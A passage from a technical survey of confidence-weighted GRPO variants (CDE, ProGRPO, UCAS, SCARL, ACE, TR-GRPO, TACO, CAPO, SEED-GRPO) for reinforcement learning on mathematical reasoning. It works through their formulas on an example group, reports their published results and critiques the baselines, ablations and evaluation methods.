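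The proof leaves out GRPO's standardisation. With it, CDE has the same problem described earlier for additive bonuses. When every response in a group is wrong, it reinforces the more uncertain ones. Suppose four wrong responses have mean NLLs of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70. With $\omega_t=1$, their total rewards are −0.80, −0.70, −0.67 and −0.67. Standardising these gives advantages of −1.68, +0.15, +0.76 and +0.76, so the update makes three wrong answers more likely. Reducing $\omega_t$ does not help unless it reaches zero, because the differences between rewards and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

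Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, give this problem as their reason for changing the advantage instead of the reward. Their method, ProGRPO, leaves groups alone if all the responses are right or all are wrong. In other groups it uses

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\alpha\,\big(c(x)-c(y_i)\big),\qquad c(y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $L$ contains roughly the 20% of tokens about which the model was least certain. The confidence $c(y)$ is the geometric mean of their probabilities, and $c(x)$ is the same quantity for the prompt's own tokens. Leaving out the easy tokens reduces the dilution that affects the ordinary mean. In a 100-token response, an uncertain token now counts for one twentieth of the average instead of one hundredth.

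The prompt term is the same for every response in a group, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient before clipping, leaving only the comparison between responses. Li and colleagues justify the prompt term as a way to adjust training to the prompt's difficulty, but the analysis in their appendix replaces it with the group's mean confidence.

An additive shift can reverse the sign of an advantage (see the previous section), but ProGRPO's default settings prevent this. Both confidences lie between 0 and 1, so with $\alpha=0.3$ the shift is always smaller than 0.3. In a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, non-zero advantages are at least 0.38 in absolute value. Reversals become possible with $\alpha$ at 0.7 or 1.0, or in a group of 16.

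### Multiplying the advantage by a weight

UCAS uses the outcome-conditioned exponential weight of the general recipe, but not the NLL. Xie and colleagues compute the confidence at each position from the logits $\ell_v$ of the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$C_t=\log\sum_{v}e^{\ell_v}-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\ell_v=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v\log p_v$$

$C_t$ is the average NLL of all the tokens in the vocabulary, each counted equally. In the three-token distribution used earlier, the NLLs are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, so $C_t$ is 1.41. If the three tokens were equally likely, it would be 1.10. A higher value means more confidence, because it means that most tokens have very low probabilities. A real vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, so this average depends almost entirely on tokens that would practically never be sampled. It may therefore rank responses quite differently from the NLL of the tokens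 the model wrote.

UCAS then makes a second adjustment at every token. It rescales the logits of the sampled tokens so that the lowest in the response becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, multiplies them by $\beta=0.01$ and subtracts each result from that token's advantage. If the subtraction would make a token's advantage negative in a correct response, UCAS sets that advantage to zero.

SCARL, from Ke and colleagues, uses the summed NLL $S_i$ to give each response a share of the group's confidence:

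$$p_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-S_i/(\tau\sigma)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(-S_j/(\tau\sigma)\big)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $S$ within the group, and $\tau=5$. A correct response gets a raw weight of $1-p_i$ and a wrong one gets $p_i$. The class normalisation from the previous section then scales the weights to average 1 among correct responses and 1 among wrong ones. If all responses in a class have the same confidence, each gets a weight of 1.

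For wrong responses, this is the exponential weight of the general recipe with $\lambda=1/\tau=0.2$, apart from the rescaling. The weights of correct responses vary much less. In a group of eight, the typical $p_i$ is 0.125. Raising it to 0.15 increases the raw weight of a wrong response by 20%, but lowers the raw weight of a correct one by only 3%. A lone success always gets a weight of 1, because there is no other correct response to compare it with. SCARL therefore does little for the rare successes described in the shared argument, and acts mainly by moving penalties from uncertain errors to confident ones.

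### Confidence relative to a reference model

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, leave correct responses unchanged. Their method, ACE, compares the current policy with the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. For a wrong response, it computes

$$c_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad \tilde A_i=A_i\,\big(1+\alpha\log(1+e^{c_i})\big),$$

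with $\alpha=1$. A positive $c_i$ means that training has made the error more likely. If $c_i$ is 2, ACE multiplies the penalty by 3.13. The factor is 1.69 at $c_i=0$ and 1.05 at $c_i=-3$.

ACE's $c_i$ measures a change in confidence, which can differ a lot from confidence itself. The model in the earlier example names Sydney as the capital of Australia with a probability of 0.95. If reinforcement learning has not changed that probability, ACE would give $c_i=0$ and treat the answer as an ordinary mistake, while a method that uses the NLL would treat it as a confident error.

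In practice, Xu and colleagues divide $c_i$ by the length of the response, which makes it the difference between two mean token NLLs and greatly narrows its range. If the reference model has a mean NLL of 0.50 and the policy has 0.30, the factor is 1.80. If the values are swapped, it is 1.60. ACE then raises all penalties by roughly 70%, with only small differences between errors. Part of its effect may come simply from weighting errors more heavily relative to successes.

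They also show how ACE relates to a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, that penalises probability gained by wrong responses. The regulariser's gradient has two parts, proportional to $\log(1+e^{c})$ and $1/(1+e^{-c})$. ACE treats $c$ as a constant and applies only the first part. At $c=0$, this part contributes 0.69 of a total of 1.19, so ACE applies about 58% of the regulariser's full gradient.

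When training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the trainer already has the reference model's log-probabilities, which is why Xu and colleagues say the score requires no extra computation. Without that penalty, ACE needs an extra pass of the reference model over every wrong response.

### The five formulas on one group

The example group from the previous section shows how much each method changes the advantages. Its four responses have mean NLLs of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and the first and last are correct.

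| Method | 1: confident success | 2: confident error | 3: less confident error | 4: uncertain success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| CDE | +0.93 | −1.02 | −0.98 | +1.07 |
| ProGRPO | +0.95 | −1.01 | −0.98 | +1.05 |
| UCAS, response weight only | +0.77 | −1.14 | −1.00 | +1.49 |
| ACE | +1.00 | −1.74 | −1.69 | +1.00 |
| SCARL | +0.92 | −1.05 | −0.95 | +1.08 |

Some of these values depend on assumptions. Those for CDE assume that its bonus has full weight ($\omega_t=1$). Those for ProGRPO assume that the least certain fifth of the tokens accounts for the whole NLL, and they use the group's mean confidence in place of the prompt term. Those for UCAS use its published strength of 0.25 and the NLL in place of its own measure. Those for ACE assume that the reference model gives every response a mean NLL of 0.40, and those for SCARL assume that every response has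 1,000 tokens.

UCAS gives the uncertain success almost twice the weight of the confident one. In CDE, ProGRPO and SCARL, the two weights differ by only 11% to 18%. Such small differences can still matter if they push in the same direction over hundreds of training steps.

### Gains over the original baselines

Several of the experiments use DAPO as the baseline. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit from 1.20 to 1.28, discards groups whose responses all have the same correctness, and averages the loss over tokens. The headline results are:

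| Method | Model | Baseline | Measure | Baseline score | Score with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | Accuracy, four tests | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| ProGRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | Pass@1, six tests | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| ProGRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | Pass@32, six tests | 54.7 | 68.5 |
| UCAS | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | Accuracy, five tests | 41.2 | 47.3 |
| UCAS | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | Accuracy, five tests | 50.5 | 56.7 |
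| ACE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | Pass@32, MATH-500 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| SCARL | Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | Pass@32, five tests | 67.1 | 69.5 |

All the tests in the table are in mathematics. The scores can't rank the methods, because the models, training data and measures differ.

Dai and colleagues trained with CDE for 300 steps, using groups of eight. The bonus raised the average score only when it faded during training. With a constant bonus, the average was 48.2, the same as GRPO's, and Pass@16 was lower than GRPO's on all three tests where it was measured. A linear decay gave 48.7, a cosine decay 49.7 and a staircase, which keeps the bonus high at first and then removes it abruptly, 50.6. This ranking would make sense if the bonus does harm in groups of failures, where a small weight has as much effect as a large one. However, Dai and colleagues compared the schedules on the same tests they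 used for the headline result, so choosing the best of four probably exaggerates the gain.

Adding the bonus to PPO instead of GRPO raised the average from 46.5 to 47.7. Another experiment measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several value estimates, which PPO learns anyway. With 16 estimates, the average reached 48.6, so a signal other than the NLL also helped.

**ProGRPO.** The gain of 13.8 points in Pass@32 is the largest in the table, but GRPO did unusually badly in this comparison. It lowered Pass@32 below the untrained model's 57.1, while ProGRPO raised it. With a 32-billion-parameter model, ProGRPO raised Pass@1 from 47.9 to 52.7 and Pass@32 from 63.1 to 72.2. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning from a larger one, the gains were 8.9 points in Pass@1 and 2.2 in Pass@32.

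Raising the strength of the shift, $\alpha$, from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered Pass@32 from 68.5 to 59.8. At 1.0 it was 56.2, close to plain GRPO. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to confidence outweighing the reward. This is consistent with the arithmetic for groups of eight, where the shift can reverse the sign of an advantage at 0.7 but not at 0.3.

Correct solutions on AIME 2024 were also more varied under ProGRPO than under GRPO. A measure of their shared wording fell from 0.93 to 0.67, and a measure of their similarity in meaning fell from 0.97 to 0.92. These values cover the whole test rather than one problem at a time. Some of the added variety may therefore come from ProGRPO solving twice as many problems, since solutions to different problems resemble each other less.

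Xie and colleagues tested **UCAS** by training on the harder problems in the MATH dataset, with groups of 16 responses, and measuring accuracy with greedy decoding. The response weight alone raised average accuracy to 44.7 for the smaller model and 54.6 for the larger one. The token adjustment alone gave 45.1 and 52.7.

The token adjustment's gain of 3.9 points is surprising because the adjustment changes each advantage by at most 0.01. It lowers the advantage of nearly every token, so its effect can accumulate, like that of a small entropy bonus, but the gain should still be confirmed with repeated runs. The full method was repeated with four random seeds on the 7-billion-parameter model and averaged 54.7, against 48.2 for DAPO. Both averages are about two points below the headline scores, but the gap between them is slightly larger than the headline gap, so a lucky run does not explain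 the full method's lead.

**ACE.** Xu and colleagues repeated training five times and gave 95% confidence intervals. On MATH-500, Pass@32 was 91.3 ± 0.5 for GRPO and 94.3 ± 0.4 with ACE. Pass@1 rose only from 73.4 ± 0.8 to 74.2 ± 0.7, so ACE mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. ACE also raised Pass@32 over GRPO by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 2.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, though the Llama model's final score of 81.5 was still below its 84.8 before training.

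Adding ACE to DAPO gave about half the gain, from 94.6 to 96.1. Both methods limit the loss of diversity, so their benefits overlap.

One ablation replaced $\log(1+e^{c})$ with $\max(0,c)$, which removes the extra penalty for errors that have not become more likely. Pass@32 was then 93.1, 1.8 points above GRPO and 1.2 below the standard version. Targeting overconfident errors therefore seems to help even without a general increase in penalties. Xu and colleagues credit the remaining 1.2 points to the smoother function, but the general increase explains them equally well. A run that multiplied every penalty by 1.7 would separate the two explanations.

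**SCARL.** Ke and colleagues tested SCARL with four base algorithms and four models. Average Pass@32 rose in 14 of the 16 combinations and fell by 0.2 points in the other two. The mean change over all 16 was a gain of 1.0 point. If the weights had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, 14 or more improvements would occur about 0.2% of the time. This consistency is better evidence for SCARL than the largest gain, 2.4 points with DAPO.

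### SCARL's ablations

Ke and colleagues ran their ablations on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The base algorithm was GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes the clipping ratio for whole responses instead of single tokens.

| Variant | Average Pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.6 |
| GSPO alone | 56.4 |
| Full SCARL, $\tau=5$ | 57.1 |
| Outcome-blind weight | 56.6 |
| Mean NLL instead of summed NLL | 55.3 |
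| No normalisation within classes | 47.0 |

Removing the class normalisation nearly eliminates the benefit of training, an effect far too large to be due to chance. In a group of eight responses with nearly equal confidences, the raw weights are about 7/8 for correct responses and 1/8 for wrong ones, so the model learns almost entirely from its successes. Designers of any method that uses different formulas for successes and failures need to check that the two have comparable scales.

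The outcome-blind result from the previous section is harder to interpret. That variant gives every response a raw weight of $1-p_i$, whether it is right or wrong. As the earlier example showed, $1-p_i$ hardly varies in a group of eight, so this variant is nearly the same as no weighting. One would expect a score close to the baseline even if the outcome did not matter. A fairer test would use $p_i$, or an exponential weight of the same strength, for every response.

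The mean NLL most closely matches the general recipe, but here it did worse than no weighting. Ke and colleagues explain that the mean does not distinguish a long response that reaches its answer indirectly from a short, direct one. The sum may instead have helped because it grows with length. If two wrong responses have the same mean NLL but 500 and 1,000 tokens, the shorter one has the lower sum and gets the larger penalty. If both are correct, the longer one gets more weight. The weighting therefore favours longer responses in both cases, which could help on difficult problems regardless of the model's confidence. Weighting by token count alone would test this.

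The results at other values of $\tau$ show how much chance may affect these comparisons. Average Pass@32 was 55.1 at $\tau=0.2$, 55.6 at 0.5, 56.2 at 2, 57.1 at 5 and 54.7 at 10. Raising $\tau$ makes the weights more equal, so a very large value would reproduce plain GSPO. SCARL with $\tau=10$ therefore lies between the full method and GSPO, yet it scored about two points below both. This dip has no obvious cause, and random variation between runs probably accounts for much of it. If so, the 1.8-point difference between the sum and the mean is not reliable evidence that either is better.

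### Entropy and the separation of right from wrong

If the argument these methods share is right, they should slow entropy collapse, and every paper reports that they do. Ke and colleagues give the most detailed figures, for the last ten training steps of Qwen3-4B-Base. One of their base algorithms, SAPO, replaces GRPO's hard clip with a smooth one.

| Base algorithm | Entropy alone | Entropy with SCARL | Change in Pass@32 |
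|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.035 | 0.050 | +1.4 |
| DAPO | 0.50 | 1.02 | +2.4 |
| GSPO | 0.12 | 0.49 | +1.5 |
| SAPO | 0.07 | 0.73 | +1.1 |

The gains in coverage do not track the changes in entropy, although Ke and colleagues call preserved entropy the immediate explanation for them. SAPO had the largest relative increase in entropy, about elevenfold, but the smallest gain in coverage. With GRPO, Pass@32 rose by 1.4 points even though entropy still collapsed.

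When Dai and colleagues used a constant CDE bonus, entropy kept fluctuating without settling and accuracy did not improve. With UCAS and ProGRPO, entropy fell early in training and then recovered, while accuracy continued to rise. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first learns a few correct answers, and that the weights can spread probability among correct responses only once groups contain several of them.

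SCARL also increased the separation between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses. Ke and colleagues measured this with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt, divided by the typical spread within each class. With DAPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, $d$ rose from 0.65 to 1.06. In two other settings it rose from 0.50 to 0.97 and from 0.95 to 1.20. If log-probabilities were normally distributed with equal spreads in both classes, the first increase would raise the AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.77.

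This comparison avoids the problem of differing difficulty because it is between responses to the same prompt. But it uses the summed log-probability, which falls as responses get longer. If training made wrong responses longer relative to correct ones, $d$ would rise even if the model's uncertainty per token stayed the same.

### Reruns by later authors

Two of the methods have done worse in experiments by other researchers. Ke and colleagues compared SCARL with other methods, including UCAS. They tried UCAS with both the default settings in its published code and the settings recommended in its paper, and reported the better result.

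| Average Pass@32, five tests | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| GRPO | 66.0 | 54.5 |
| UCAS | 59.9 | 48.1 |
| DAPO with SCARL | 69.5 | 58.0 |

UCAS improved the larger model about half as much as GRPO did, and the smaller one less than half as much. The original UCAS paper, however, reported a clear gain over DAPO, which is usually a stronger baseline than GRPO.

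The rerun changed several things at once. Xie and colleagues used models already specialised in mathematics, groups of 16 and the MATH dataset, while Ke and colleagues used general base models, groups of eight and other training problems. Their main measures also differed, but that can't explain the reversal, because UCAS had beaten DAPO on Pass@k in its own paper. Researchers also have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own. The rerun therefore doesn't refute the original result, which held over four seeds, but it shows that the published settings can fail badly on another model, even though UCAS standardises confidence partly to avoid depending on the model.

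Wang and colleagues used CDE as a baseline in their CAPO experiments and tested how well each trained model's confidence could select an answer. For every problem in AIME 2024 and 2025, the model generated 16 responses. Each response counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by $\exp(-\bar u)$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the answer with the largest total was selected. CDE scored lower than GRPO with both a 1.5-billion-parameter model (16.67% versus 20.33%) and a 7-billion-parameter model (31.66% versus 33.33%).

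The two tests contain 60 problems in total, so the gaps amount to about two problems and one problem. The procedure is also close to a simple majority vote, since a mean NLL of 0.20 gives a vote of 0.82 and a mean NLL of 0.70 still gives 0.50. These results give no sign that CDE's accuracy gain carries over to a different model and a different use, but they do not contradict the gain itself, which Dai and colleagues measured on another model without voting.

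### Checkpoints, seeds and test sets

Ke and colleagues evaluated every run at 30 checkpoints and reported the one with the best average on the five test sets, which inflates every score. If a run's results fluctuated independently around a fixed level with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 30 would be about two points above that level. The methods benefit equally only if their results fluctuate equally. The training curves provide some reassurance. SCARL with DAPO led all the others at 20 of the 30 checkpoints, and its average lead in Pass@32 over the last ten was 1.6 points.

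The SCARL paper also chose $\tau$ by comparing scores on those same tests, as Li and colleagues did for ProGRPO's $\alpha$. It then kept $\tau=5$ for all 16 combinations, so the 15 that weren't used to choose $\tau$ test it more fairly. A separate validation set would avoid both problems.

Pass@32 has more than one definition. Ke and colleagues compute it by drawing 32 responses at random, with replacement, from the 32 that the model wrote. If only one of the model's responses is correct, the draw misses it 36% of the time, so the problem scores 0.64, whereas the usual estimator would give it 1. Their scores therefore depend partly on how often the model solves each problem, and are not directly comparable with the Pass@32 scores for ACE.

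The competition tests are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. ACE's improvement from 33.7 to 36.4 in Pass@32 on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one problem. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this test because its size limits precision more than variation between training runs does. Among the main results, the only repeated runs are the four seeds for UCAS and five for ACE.

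The models had at most 8 billion parameters, except for a 32-billion-parameter model in one ProGRPO experiment. Most training runs capped responses at between 3,000 and 8,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues caution that changes in confidence may behave differently in responses longer than 10,000 tokens, and that dividing by length may then need refinement.

Evidence from outside mathematics is limited but favourable. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. ProGRPO raised its average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 34.9% under GRPO to 36.5%, while Pass@16 rose only from 53.8% to 54.1%. Xie and colleagues trained models on mathematics alone and then tested them on other subjects. The model trained with UCAS scored 14.8% on LiveCodeBench, against 9.2% with DAPO, and 70.8% against 67.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A program can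 check answers to both programming problems and MMLU questions, so these results do not show how the methods would behave with graded or uncertain rewards.

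## Reasons to learn less from uncertain responses

Other methods weaken the training signal from text to which the model assigned low probability. The argument for them starts from the logit rule, which makes the push on a sampled token of probability $p$ proportional to $1-p$. Plain GRPO therefore already pushes a token of probability 0.1 nine times as hard as one of probability 0.9.

Plain GRPO already pushes the tokens of uncertain responses harder, and giving those responses more weight increases the difference. In the example group, the confident success has a mean NLL of 0.20 and the uncertain one 0.70. If all the tokens within a response had the same probability, that probability would be 0.82 in the confident response and 0.50 in the uncertain one. Plain GRPO would then push each token of the uncertain response 2.8 times as hard, and the exponential weight of the general recipe would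 raise this to 4.7 times.

### How improbable tokens dominate an update

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, measured how low-probability tokens affect updates to a 7-billion-parameter model learning logic puzzles with GRPO. Updating only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the model's token probabilities in almost the same pattern as updating on every token. It also changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating on those tokens alone did.

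This is because the gradient on the logits has an entry of $1-p$ for the sampled token and negative entries for all other tokens, which add up to $-(1-p)$. Its length therefore lies between about $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient at every earlier layer also lies between two multiples of $1-p$, as long as each layer stretches vectors by a bounded amount. But if each of 20 layers could halve or double a gradient, the upper bound would be about a trillion times the lower one. The gradient norms that Yang and colleagues measured were roughly proportional to $1-p$, which is better evidence than the theorem.

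They argue that this dominance does harm because all tokens share the same parameters. An update should raise the probability of every token with a positive advantage, but slightly fewer than half of such tokens with probabilities above 0.75 became more probable. However, a token at 0.99 has a tiny gradient and almost no room to rise, so many of these moves in the wrong direction may be negligible.

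Less probable tokens get larger pushes but are sampled less often. The sampler draws a token of probability 0.9 nine times as often as one of probability 0.1, so their total pushes over many samples are equal. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that in on-policy training, problems the model already solves well dominate the learning signal, and problems with low success rates contribute little. A rare solution can therefore get a large push each time it appears and still become less likely over the course of training.

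### Methods that favour probable tokens

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by a factor that rises with its probability:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\big[\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})+(1-\alpha)\big]\,A_i$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, the paper's setting for logic puzzles, a token of probability 0.1 keeps 73% of its advantage and a token of probability 0.9 keeps 97%. This reduces the less probable token's push from 9 times the other's to 6.8 times. With $\alpha=0.1$, the setting for mathematics, the ratio falls only to 8.3, so improbable tokens still dominate.

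The other remedy, Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti), splits the tokens in each batch at a probability of 0.5 and updates on the less probable ones first. If that update lowers the probability of a more probable token when it should have raised it, the token's $1-p$ grows, so the second update raises its probability more strongly. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order, the model did worse than with plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data.

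Le, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, introduce TR-GRPO, which uses the weight

$$w=\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,[\sigma(p/\tau)-\mu],\,L,\,U\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function; $\alpha$, $\tau$ and $\mu$ are constants; and $L$ and $U$ are the smallest and largest weights allowed. No gradient flows through $p$.

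One argument for learning less from uncertain responses is that it may improve generalisation. A model should do better on new problems if small changes to its parameters hardly raise its loss. To first order, that rise is proportional to the gradient norm, and reducing the largest token gradients reduces the norm. But halving the entire loss would also halve the norm without making any solution generalise better, so a smaller norm alone is weak evidence of better generalisation.

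Their other argument is that the tokens a model is more certain of tend to matter more to the solution. The frequent tokens with the highest average probability were mostly operators, brackets and variable names, where one error can ruin a solution. Those with the lowest were replaceable words such as "particular" and "location". But these averages don't show how much a token mattered at a given position. A minus sign may have a high probability almost everywhere and still determine the answer at the one step where the model was unsure.

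TR-GRPO also puts the weight inside the clip, so it clips $w\rho$ instead of $\rho$. At the first step $\rho$ is 1, so with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token in a correct response gets no reinforcement if its weight exceeds 1.2, and a token in a wrong response gets no penalty if its weight is below 0.8. Weights above 1.2 would therefore make the method ignore the most probable tokens in correct responses, the opposite of its purpose.

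The main test was a set of puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The mathematics scores are averages over several benchmarks after training on two different problem sets.

| Accuracy (%) | GRPO | Advantage Reweighting | Lopti | TR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, 3B model | 39 | 53 | 54 | 63 |
| Mathematics, 7B model, DeepScaleR problems | 39.0 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 43.1 |
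| Mathematics, 7B model, Open-Reasoner-Zero problems | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 42.5 |

The gains are large on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. Combining Advantage Reweighting with Lopti raised the puzzle score to 57% but did not improve mathematics further. All the GRPO scores in Le and colleagues' mathematics comparison are identical to Yang and colleagues', so Le and colleagues evidently reused the published baseline. Differences in set-up may therefore explain part of TR-GRPO's lead. More than half of TR-GRPO's 4.1-point gain on the DeepScaleR problems comes from solving about four more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems within 16 attempts.

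TR-GRPO also raised the average accuracy of search agents, from 13.8% to 27.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 35.2% to 40.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. An ablation on the puzzles reversed the weighting, replacing each weight $w$ with $2-w$ to favour improbable tokens. This scored 39%, the same as equal weights, while random weights scored 41%.

### Later tests and the number of updates per batch

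Advantage Reweighting has performed less well in later comparisons. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured its gains over GRPO on three models as 1.0, 1.1 and 0.2 points, averaged over three runs on eight benchmarks.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) tested a baseline called AR-Lopti, whose name suggests both remedies together, against DAPO. The paper also tested the policy of *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which keeps only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. That earlier work had found that discarding the rest did not hurt and could even help, especially in larger models. The new comparison used either 2 or 16 updates per batch of responses:

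| Score (%) | Mathematics, 2 | Mathematics, 16 | Number puzzles, 2 | Number puzzles, 16 | Questions about tables, 2 | Questions about tables, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 38.7 | 36.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 65.8 |
| AR-Lopti | 33.4 | 26.5 | 65.8 | 57.4 | 68.9 | 66.6 |
| High-entropy 20% only | 35.4 | 35.0 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 64.3 | 61.8 |
| Low-entropy 80% only | 35.6 | 30.1 | 61.8 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 65.1 |

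The paper attributes the gains reported for two opposite policies to a difference in the number of updates per batch. Yang and colleagues made 2, and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* made 16. The variance of the probability ratio $\rho$ is roughly proportional to $(1-p)^2$, so the ratio spreads nine times as widely for a token of probability 0.1 as for one of 0.9. After two updates, few ratios have reached the clipping limits, and improbable tokens have the most influence on training. After many updates, clipping removes a large share of the improbable tokens, and probable tokens have more influence. Reducing the weight of improbable tokens would then help in the first case and hurt in the second.

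Measurements of gradient norms support this account, but the scores support it only partly. In mathematics, training only on high-entropy tokens gains an advantage over training only on low-entropy ones when the number of updates rises, as predicted. But on the number puzzles, it has a large advantage at 2 updates and none at 16, and on questions about tables, training only on low-entropy tokens does better at both settings. Training on all the tokens does better than either restriction in mathematics and on the number puzzles.

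Completely removing either the probable or the improbable tokens seems to be a mistake in most settings. Yang and colleagues found that masking the probable tokens clearly hurt GRPO. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that excluding improbable tokens also hurt training, and that these rare tokens accounted for most of the gradient in a DAPO step.

### Faulty steps in correct responses

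A second reason is that a correct answer can follow bad reasoning. Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in the correct responses that a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote during its first 50 GRPO updates. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint, and GRPO reinforced them along with the rest of each response. One response to a geometry problem reached the right answer after broken formulas and stray Korean text.

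Low probability alone doesn't identify such errors, because it can also mean that several continuations were reasonable. Their method, TACO, therefore compares the sampled token's NLL with the token entropy $H_t$, which is the NLL the model would expect at that position:

$$r_t=-\log p_t-H_t-\log(1/\alpha)$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, the last term is 4.6. At an entropy of 0.5, only tokens with probabilities below about 0.006 get a positive score, and at an entropy of 2 the limit drops to about 0.0014. In correct responses, the method multiplies the advantage of tokens with a positive score by $1-0.9\,(1-e^{-r_t})$, which approaches 0.1 for the most surprising tokens, and it leaves the penalties for wrong responses unchanged.

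TACO raised the average score by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO on four models. In an ablation on the smallest model, it scored 31.7%, compared with 29.8% when it used probability without entropy and 27.0% when it reduced the advantages of randomly chosen tokens. Reducing the flagged tokens' advantages also worked better than setting them to zero, which scored 29.1%. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) draws a similar distinction among improbable tokens, filtering out those presumed to be noise and protecting the rest.

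CAPO's filter applies the idea to whole responses. Wang and colleagues drop correct responses with a base-model perplexity above 2.5, which they consider probable lucky guesses, and wrong responses with a perplexity below 1.05, which they consider nearly sound reasoning. In mean token NLL, these limits are 0.92 and 0.049. They are roughly quartiles of the base model's perplexities, so the filter initially drops about a quarter of each group.

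Lucky guesses are more common when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 2% of its responses to a hard problem and guesses in the rest. With four answer options, 92% of its correct responses are guesses. If a guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, as with many numerical answers, 5% of them are. The filter is therefore better justified for multiple-choice questions than for the mathematics problems on which Wang and colleagues tested it.

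Without the filter, the policy's entropy rose and accuracy stalled or fell, so CAPO's extra weight on uncertain successes makes training unstable unless the extremes are filtered out. The dropped successes weren't necessarily guesses, since reinforcing any very improbable text tends to raise entropy. Tightening the limits to 1.25 and 2.1 made little difference.

The lower limit is harder to defend. A 1,000-token solution with a single wrong digit can have a perplexity below 1.05, and so can a fluent statement of a misconception. The filter exempts both from any penalty, although training should correct entrenched errors like the misconception.

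### Prompts with conflicting answers

A third approach reduces the whole update on prompts where the model's answers disagree, because the model may not yet be able to solve them reliably. *SEED-GRPO* sorts the $G$ responses into $K$ clusters $C_k$ with identical final answers, estimates semantic entropy, and scales every advantage in the group by the same factor:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(C_k\mid x),\qquad \hat A_i=A_i\,f\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{SE}(x)}{\log G}\right)$$

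The function $f$ decreases as entropy rises, and the best results came from a linear version with $\alpha=0.02$. The entropy estimate is an average over clusters, which gives small clusters a lot of influence. If five of six responses agree and each response counts equally, the estimate is 0.99, while the usual formula, which weights each cluster by its probability, gives 0.45.

With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and groups of eight responses, SEED-GRPO's best run averaged 56.6% on five benchmarks, against 51.4% for Dr. GRPO. Three such SEED-GRPO runs averaged 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Training length may explain some of the gap, because the 56.6% run lasted 928 steps and the baseline 400. After 384 steps, SEED-GRPO scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, against 43.3% for Dr. GRPO, and 81.4% on MATH-500, against 80.0%. Doubling the group size to 16 raised SEED-GRPO's best five-benchmark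 average to 58.2%.

The size of the intervention is another reason for doubt. If the linear version is $f(x)=1-x$ and the entropy cannot exceed $\log G$, then $\alpha=0.02$ shrinks an advantage by at most 2%, which is unlikely to explain a gain of several points.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, object to semantic entropy itself because it depends only on how probability is divided among clusters of responses. It ignores how far apart the clusters are and how much the responses within each one differ. A nearly correct solution and a completely misguided one count as equal disagreement, although they can move the parameters in very different directions.

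Their other objection is that semantic entropy does not depend on the rewards. Suppose four of eight responses give one answer and four give another. The entropy is the same whether one answer is correct, which provides a strong learning signal, or both are wrong, which provides none. This problem especially affects SEED-GRPO because it clusters responses by final answer. It keeps the full update only for groups with zero entropy, but all the responses in such a group have the same answer and therefore the same reward, so their advantages are zero.

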